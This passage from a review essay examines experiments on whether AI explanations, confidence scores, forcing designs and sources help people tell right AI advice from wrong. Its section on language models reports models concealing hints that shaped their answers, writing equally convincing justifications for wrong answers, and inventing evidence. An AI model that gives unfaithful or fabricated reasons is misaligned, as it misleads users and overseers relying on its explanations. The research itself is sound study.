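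The clinicians judged two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They then judged six with an AI's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and from a model with a systematic bias for the other three. Of the clinicians, 226 also saw image-based explanations of the predictions, and 231 did not. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

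| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm. Even the top of the interval is well below the 11.3 points by which the biased advice reduced accuracy. Clinicians who saw explanations did slightly better with both models, as one would expect if explanations improved discernment, but the differences are too small and uncertain to show that they did.

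The explanations failed even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians surely know that low bone density does not cause pneumonia, but they may not have looked closely, or may not have realised what the highlighted area meant. A doctor who sees colour over the ribs on an X-ray has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, and medical training alone may not be enough for that. Clinicians may also have understood the explanation and still given weight to the advice. The experiment does not show which of these happened, and each calls for a different remedy.

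Other research with professionals is less informative about wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they could hide a gain in one group and a loss in the other. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

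*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians follow advice more often will improve their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects and recommend testing it.

### Trusting an explanation because it is there

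In a social psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the person asking gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the person gave only the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar study of a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten saw "placebic" explanations, such as that the app needed the details because the algorithm required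 them.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. On most of the other questions about trust, the median was the same for both kinds of explanation. Four people in each group that received explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

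The result is suggestive, but the groups are tiny, and a difference between none and four out of ten could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The placebic explanations also had some content. One told people they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise. The four who chose it in the group with real explanations mentioned the app's high certainty instead.

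Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. The hotel-review experiment supports this advice because random highlighting produced most of the accuracy gain that real heat maps did.

People do not accept every explanation, however. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed. They were responding to how plausible the explanations were, which helps only if plausible explanations accompany right advice. If the model is accurate for reasons that make no sense to people, they will trust it too little.

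Papenmeier, in a master's thesis, also found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, but that the classifier's accuracy mattered more, and that meaningful explanations could not trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This seems to contradict Lakkaraju and Bastani, who used explanations to get people to trust a model that almost no one trusted after seeing its rules. But the law students in their study never watched the model decide a case, so the explanation was nearly all they had to go on. Experience of a system's mistakes may protect people from a persuasive explanation. If so, the danger is greatest when a system is new, or when its mistakes take years to discover.

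The broadest evidence on trust comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* by Atf and Lewis (2025). They combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.17 to 0.22), so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results, and it is weak by the scale they cite. It also varied a good deal between studies. Based on the spread they report, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4, depending on the setting.

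A stronger correlation would still not be evidence of calibration, because it doesn't measure whether trust in the systems was warranted. Suppose people use two systems, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and without explanations expect each to be right 75% of the time.

| | Trust in the 90% system | Trust in the 60% system | Average trust | Average error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
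| No explanations | 75% | 75% | 75% | 15 points |
| Explanations that raise all trust | 85% | 85% | 85% | 15 points |
| Explanations that calibrate trust | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0 points |

If people trust one system too little and another too much by the same amount, explanations that raise trust in both by that amount produce a positive correlation between explainability and trust, but leave trust on average as far from the right level as before. Explanations that calibrate trust perfectly produce no correlation, because trust in one system rises as much as trust in the other falls. To learn about calibration from their 90 studies, Atf and Lewis would have needed to know how well each system performed and whether explanations moved trust towards the level that performance justified. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by survey or questionnaire, so the correlation is only a rough guide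 to whether people followed the systems' advice.

### When the argument works

The argument is strongest when the explanation gives users something to check that bears directly on the answer. Users must also be able to check it faster than they could do the task alone, know enough to recognise a failure, and care enough about the result to check. The large mazes met all these conditions. In such cases, the explanation need not describe the model's reasoning, and its mere presence can do little harm, because a user who sees that the suggested route crosses a wall is unlikely to be reassured by the explanation.

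Users who can't check the answer have to judge the advice by the model's reasons. The explanation then does have to be accurate about what the model used, and bad reasons have to be sufficiently more common with wrong advice than with right advice. In the hundred cases, they have to be more than about 1.8 times as common for a user who already disagrees with the AI (22 divided by 12), and more than four times as common for a user with no opinion. Before testing an explanation on users, a developer could estimate this ratio by having experts rate explanations without knowing whether the advice was right.

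A loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay, but she can check the figures the model used. If the explanation shows that the advice depended on an income of $90,000 and the payslips add up to $19,000, she can find the error in a minute without knowing anything about machine learning. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, 3 because of errors like this and 17 because applicants with accurate files behaved unexpectedly. An officer who catches all 3 and otherwise follows the AI will get 83 cases right instead of 80. To catch any of the other 17, she would need information about the applicants that the model didn't have.

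## Interface designs intended to improve calibration

Users who can't spot an AI's mistakes from an explanation might do better with a different interface. Designers have tried showing how confident the model is, making people think before they see its advice, warning them about its weaknesses, letting them question it, and giving them evidence without advice. Each of these could change how often people follow the AI, but a design improves their discernment only if it widens the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

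### Confidence scores

If a model's confidence scores are accurate, showing them beside the advice lets users rely on the AI when the score is high and on their own judgement when it is low.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 people used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, making their own prediction first and then choosing between it and the model's. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The model's confidence was spread evenly from 50% to 100% across the 40 cases, so an unusual number of them were low-confidence cases. Across all 40, the model was right 75% of the time and participants alone 65%.

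People who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when the score was above 80%, while people who saw no scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had this effect even when the prediction was hidden and people had to choose whether to let the model decide without seeing its answer. Because the scores closely matched the model's actual success rates, people trusted the model more in cases where it was more likely to be right. However, showing the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of final decisions.

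Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people and the model struggled with the same cases. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the model must have been right in most disagreements at every level. A participant with no other information would therefore have done best by ignoring the confidence scores and always following the model.

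Scores can still help people who insist on sometimes overruling the AI. Suppose that 10 of the 34 disagreements in the hundred cases have a high score, and the AI is right in 9 of them. The other 24 have a low score, and the AI is right in 13. A user who switches to the AI's answer in 17 disagreements chosen at random gets 17 of the 34 right on average. Switching in all 10 high-score cases and a random 7 of the others raises that average to 20.6. This is a gain in discernment, but always following the AI would get 22 right. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss a gain of this size.

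To outperform the AI, users need a group of cases that they judge better than it does. The low-confidence cases in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment were probably such a group. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants a similar advantage by telling them each person's marital status, the most informative fact, and training one version of the model without it. But this version was nearly as accurate as the full one (83% against 84% on test data), and having the extra fact made no clear difference to how participants used the advice.

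In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scores with a chart of feature weights. They hoped that no bar would stand out in doubtful cases and that people would take this as a warning. But people switched about equally often at every level of confidence, much as they did with plain advice. The experiment compared only nine people who saw the charts with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

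Confidence scores may also affect professionals. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. Everyone completed five sessions of ten images in the same order. They worked without the AI in the first session and saw its diagnosis in the second. The third session added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, the fourth added the suspected tumour's location, and the fifth showed which parts of that location were more and less certain.

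When the AI's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted its suggestions less than in the session without probabilities (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with them less and took longer. Confidence of 90% or more did not significantly raise trust, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase. Adding the tumour's location raised stress by 0.39 points, but no session significantly changed how mentally demanding clinicians found the work.

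These effects may come from the difficulty of the images rather than from the displayed scores. An AI tends to be less confident about images that are hard to read, and clinicians would probably take longer over those images even without a score. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two explanations by comparing cases of equal AI confidence with and without a displayed score. Rezaeian and colleagues could not make this comparison because they did not record the AI's confidence in the session without scores.

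They also conclude from a fall in diagnostic accuracy that high confidence led clinicians to over-rely on the AI. The printed figures are a fall of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). For both to be correct, the second estimate would need a standard error about 30 times as large as the first, whereas the two standard errors for trust are nearly equal. If the two estimates or the two p-values were swapped in the table, both standard errors would be about 3.7 points, which is far more plausible. The significant fall would then be 8.7 points, and it would belong to high confidence if the estimates were swapped or to low confidence if the p-values were. If it belongs to low confidence, harder images would explain it without any over-reliance.

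### Making people think first

Doctors interrupt snap judgements with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied these to AI advice. They argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general idea of whether the AI is any good, so the interface has to make them examine the explanations.

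Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also displayed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. There were three forcing designs:

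- People made their own choice first and could then revise it.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs (p = 0.003). They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI found it on 49% of the same questions, so wrong advice lowered accuracy considerably even with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

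Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Since the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the advice was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore widened the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, from about 8 percentage points to 19. Overall accuracy hardly changed because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so a small loss in accuracy when the advice was right nearly cancelled a large gain when it was wrong.

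People seem to have judged the AI's advice better, not just used it less. If they had simply ignored the AI often enough to get 27% of the questions right when its advice was wrong, they would have ignored it on nearly half of all questions, and their overall accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. This calculation uses rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the gap directly, but the result is the most encouraging for any of these designs.

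The task probably helped forcing work. The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the pasta, say, was missing. Forcing can make people look at an explanation, but the explanation must also contain evidence of the error. When people chose both the ingredient to remove and the one to add, forcing did not significantly reduce over-reliance (30% against 26%).

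Most experiments on reliance already ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, so the over-reliance they report occurs despite one kind of forcing. Committing to an answer protects people from wrong advice only if they are more likely to keep their answer when it is right. In the visual-puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by 42%. If people are also confident in their wrong answers, deciding first will make them reject corrections.

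Waiting for advice would take up 50 minutes a day for an officer who reviews 100 loans. People also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), though not more difficult to work with. Average trust and liking were slightly, but not significantly, lower. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between acceptability and performance, because people handled wrong advice best in the designs they trusted and liked least.

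The study also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thought. The forcing designs cut over-reliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers, but the fall from 50% to 37% among low scorers was not significant. Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. That is possible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. When the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking hard, and from 9% to 26% for the others). The groups differed more on the complete decision, where people who enjoy thinking hard improved from 2% to 11% and the others from 3% to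 6%.

### Warning people about the model's limits

An easier approach is to tell people about the AI's weaknesses before they start. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues gave each of five groups a different introduction. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both kinds. The fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction.

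People who received this warning gave significantly different case-by-case trust ratings from people who saw no examples. But when Ventura and colleagues measured how far these ratings were from six benchmarks of the AI's performance, the two groups differed on only three. Their answers to the final trust questionnaire did not differ once the analysis adjusted for factors such as general readiness to trust AI. Whether the examples showed successes or failures made no detectable difference, and people's calibration did not improve over the fifteen cases.

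A general warning may bring people's average trust closer to the AI's accuracy without helping them find its mistakes. A warning could help them find mistakes if it named something they could see in the case, such as a blurred photograph, and if the AI did worse on such cases. This experiment could not test whether the warning helped participants catch mistakes when making decisions, because they rated predictions and never had to accept or reject one.

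### Letting people ask questions

People want different things from an explanation, and a conversational interface lets them ask for what they want. It might also keep them engaged for longer. He et al. tested this in their loan experiment by giving five groups of about 61 people the same advice through different interfaces.

One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature weights and counterfactuals, and could switch between them. Two groups reached the same explanations through a scripted conversation, choosing questions from buttons and menus. For one of these groups, the script steered people towards the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The fifth group typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which picked suitable explanations and put them into words. (He and colleagues added this last group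 as a follow-up, outside their registered plan.)

The AI was right on 70% of the loans. In the table, "right advice followed" is relative AI reliance (RAIR), and "wrong advice followed" is 1 minus relative self-reliance (RSR).

| What people used | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 43% | 62% | 22 minutes |
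| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted conversation | 60% | 77% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted conversation about the user's reasons | 52% | 74% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 48% | 89% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every explanation screen made people follow wrong advice significantly more often than they did with advice alone. Only the scripted conversation significantly increased how often they followed right advice, by 25 points, but it increased how often they followed wrong advice by 34 points. Final accuracy did not differ significantly. So the conversations made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging it. The forcing designs in the meal experiment, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong advice much more than on right advice.

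All five groups followed wrong advice more often than right advice, which suggests that the AI's mistakes happened to be persuasive. Each person judged ten loans, and the AI was wrong on three, so each person's rate of following wrong advice is based on at most three loans. Comparing the groups is more informative than looking at each group's rates alone, since everyone judged the same loans.

People who used the dashboard or a scripted conversation rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice. They did not rate it as significantly more reliable or report significantly more general trust in it. Across participants, people who felt they understood the system better and trusted it more tended to over-rely on it more. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people mistake a fluent explanation for a thorough understanding.

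The researchers also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three features each person considered most important with the features that most influenced the model. The scripted conversations were no better than the dashboard on this measure. The GPT-4 conversation was the most flexible, and its users spent nearly three times as long as people given plain advice, but they scored significantly worse than the other groups given explanations and followed the model's mistakes the most.

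### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) thinks the recommendation itself is the problem. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls an AI that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". When he described the two friends at a talk, three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster.

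His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three likely conditions out of seven possible ones, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then select the other conditions to see the evidence for and against each.

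Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option, and that ordinary explanations make this worse because they only defend that option. He says forcing designs have the same problem because they only delay the recommendation. He also argues that experts naturally begin with a hunch and test it. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, the best performers settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

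Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal by asking people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured the evidence with a formula from probability theory:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this price class) / P(feature | the other classes) ]

A positive weight is evidence for the price class, and a negative weight is evidence against it. Suppose 60% of high-price houses have top-quality construction, compared with 20% of the others. Top-quality construction then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.10. If 30% of high-price houses have no fireplace, compared with 45% of the others, the lack of a fireplace has a weight of log 0.67, or about −0.41. Adding the two weights, which assumes the two facts are independent, gives 0.69 and doubles the odds of a high price. If a third of all houses are in the high class, the odds rise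 from 1:2 to 1:1.

Le and colleagues compared three groups. The first saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, the second saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three price classes, also without the prediction. They report that the third group made better decisions than either of the others. It followed wrong predictions much less often than the first group, and missed right ones slightly more often. This pattern suggests better discernment, but the team scored decisions with the Brier score, which also rewards people for being less sure when they are wrong.

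It is less clear that removing the recommendation produced the benefit, because the third group also saw evidence about three price classes, while the first saw evidence about only one. Testing another group with both the recommendation and all the evidence would show which change mattered. The third group did better than the second although neither saw a recommendation, which suggests that the extra evidence helped considerably.

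Hiding the recommendation may not keep it from the user. In the house-price experiment, the data had equal numbers of houses in each class, so the model's prediction was the class with the highest total weight, and anyone who added up the evidence would know it. Zhang and colleagues did not test their charts with the prediction hidden because people could work it out from the bars. If the evidence is misleading, a user who follows it will make the same mistake as one who follows the recommendation. People in the house-price experiment who were given all the evidence used it more, and their own background knowledge less, than the other groups did.

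Miller's proposal also inspired the loan experiment's scripted conversation about the user's own reasons. This conversation did not significantly increase trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary conversation. But He and colleagues still showed everyone the AI's recommendation, so they tested only part of the proposal.

Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also proposes it for experts in fields such as medicine and law, but acknowledges that they may prefer a simple recommendation. The house-price experiment tested the design on lay people recruited online, who are quite unlike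 the experts Miller has in mind.

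## Explanations written by language models

Methods such as SHAP and LIME compute an explanation from a model by a fixed procedure. A language model usually writes its explanation the same way it writes its advice, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers train these models partly on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. This process doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes how the model arrived at its advice, or that it will look worse when the advice is wrong.

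### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers who study language models usually call fidelity "faithfulness". If a model gives its answer first and its reasons afterwards, the written reasons can't have influenced the answer, although they may still accurately describe how the model reached it. Reasoning models write a long thinking trace before they answer the user. The trace can influence the answer, but the user may never see it.

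*Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether language models acknowledged the hints when given questions with hints about the answer. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Suppose a language model reads a loan file in which a manager has written "should be fine". The model mentions the remark in its thinking trace and recommends approval, but the explanation it gives the loan officer includes only income and savings. The officer may agree with both reasons without learning that the recommendation partly repeats her manager's opinion.

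The percentages come from a keyword search, so the paper treats them as a rough guide to the size of the gap. An answer might also leave out a hint to be brief, and a model can mention a hint without having used it. In the same study, two automated classifiers gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, and their results differed most for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user.

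Many users assume that the reasons a language model gives for an answer are the real ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses explained, more or less faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

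As Fok and Weld argue, unfaithful reasons do less harm when the user can check the answer itself. Most experiments with users have asked factual questions, where an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether its claims are true and whether people notice when they are false.

### Equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers

For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues took twelve factual questions with two possible answers each. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one paragraph explaining why the right answer was correct and another explaining why the wrong answer was correct. Participants rated how well these paragraphs justified the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

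Language models can argue both sides of more serious questions too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models changed average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. However, very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections undid the effect of arguing for it. The researchers had told the models which side to take and allowed them to lie, so the experiment doesn't show how often models make a false case unprompted.

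The length of an explanation can also mislead readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence the model assigned to them. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

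### Checking claims with a model's help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations written by language models help people check facts. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. GPT-3.5-turbo, given ten relevant Wikipedia passages per claim, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

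| What people saw with the claim | People's accuracy when the model's verdict was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| The model's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People given the explanation were about as accurate overall (74%) as people given the passages (73%), and took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But they accepted 65% of the model's wrong verdicts. Their answers matched its right verdicts 22 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. The difference was 33 points among people who read the passages and never saw a verdict, so the passages did more to help people tell true claims from false ones. No group saw a verdict without an explanation, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the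 over-reliance came from the explanation rather than the verdict.

People who rejected a wrong verdict most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of the reasons they gave). One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model labeled it false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in a Bronx cemetery.

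Asking the model to argue both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made people less accurate on claims where the model's single verdict would have been right. They had to choose between two arguments, and the model could make up evidence for the false one. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth. Sometimes the model failed to argue the wrong side, and both arguments reached the same conclusion. This revealed the correct answer, but designers can't rely on such failures if models become better at arguing.

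### Sources and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
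|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Two of the differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Comparing the rows is more useful. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper does not report that difference as significant. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

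Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the two rates come from different questions, and something else about those three may have made people doubt the answers.

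### Quoting evidence from the question

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer. It then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%.

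The paper reports that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers "12% more often". It repeats the figure without giving a baseline or specifying whether the increase is in percent or percentage points. If teams otherwise abandoned 60% of their wrong answers, a 12% increase would bring the rate to about 67%, while a 12-point increase would bring it to 72%.

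The figure also does not show that citing clues caused the change. Nobody assigned the explanations at random, and Gor and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. An AI system that cites clues may also be more accurate, or may cite them mainly on easier questions.

They also measured 57 features of each explanation and looked at which ones predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that the team would choose its answer. GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was among the best predictors of whether the AI was right. The best predictor of the team's choice was whether the explanation contained quotation marks, but this was a weak predictor of whether the AI was right. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked high as a predictor of both.

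In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, participants often found explanations convincing because the explanations quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Advising designers to have models cite evidence is therefore risky, because quotations can lead people to trust an answer whether or not they support it.

Explanations may also have had little influence on most of the quiz teams' decisions. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed only 4.4% of the teams' revisions to an explanation, and more than half to agreement between the two AI systems.

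### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A single answer can combine well-established facts with guesses, so some designers mark uncertainty within the text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone could open links or search the web. The first group saw no uncertainty estimates, the second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram of the argument with a percentage for each step. The fourth saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

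Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. (The paper's table gives slightly different figures with the same pattern.) The shading shows how likely the model was to write a particular word, not how likely the statement is to be true. For example, the probability of "big" can be low just because "large" was also a likely choice.

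The diagram of the argument did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people given no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups and did not differ significantly.

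The uncertainty figures may have been too unreliable to help. The model gave wrong answers about the approval history of the drug dupilumab and the side effects of the contraceptive Ocella, but the screen showed 87% uncertainty for the first answer and only 42% for the second. The researchers left the figures uncalibrated to reflect what current systems would display.

Expressing uncertainty in words has had better results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers began with "I'm not sure, but..." The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method is limited by how well the model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy.

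### Whether cheaper checking explains the results

A source can make an answer easier to check because the user no longer has to find the evidence. Marked uncertainty shows the user what to check but does not make the checking easier. This difference would explain why sources helped in one experiment and marked uncertainty did not in another, although the two experiments used different questions and participants.

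Data on who opened the links partly support this idea. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

On these figures, sources raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers by about 8 points. A little over half of that gain came from cases where people opened a link. The rest came from cases where they didn't, and is small enough to be due to chance. The split is also rough because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

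Sometimes a source's title alone is enough to cast doubt on a wrong answer. In the medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered that US regulators had approved spironolactone for treating acne. One of the sources listed under its answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means that regulators have not approved a drug for that use.

However, it isn't enough for a check to be quick. The explanations in the fact-checking experiment took much less time to read than the passages, but they came from the same model as the verdict and could repeat its mistake. The diagram of uncertain steps was also quick to consult, but it drew people away from outside evidence. Quick checks seem to help when they compare the answer with something the model did not write, provided that evidence is sound. Kim and colleagues used only real, relevant sources, and they warn that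 fake or broken links could lend an answer credibility it doesn't deserve.

### From older models to the systems of late 2026

The experiments on decisions used models that were well behind the best available by October 2026. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, Kim and colleagues GPT-4o, and Villavicencio and colleagues GPT-4o-mini. The quiz teams' partners used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Command-R. The models in *Lie to Me* are more recent, but that study had no users.

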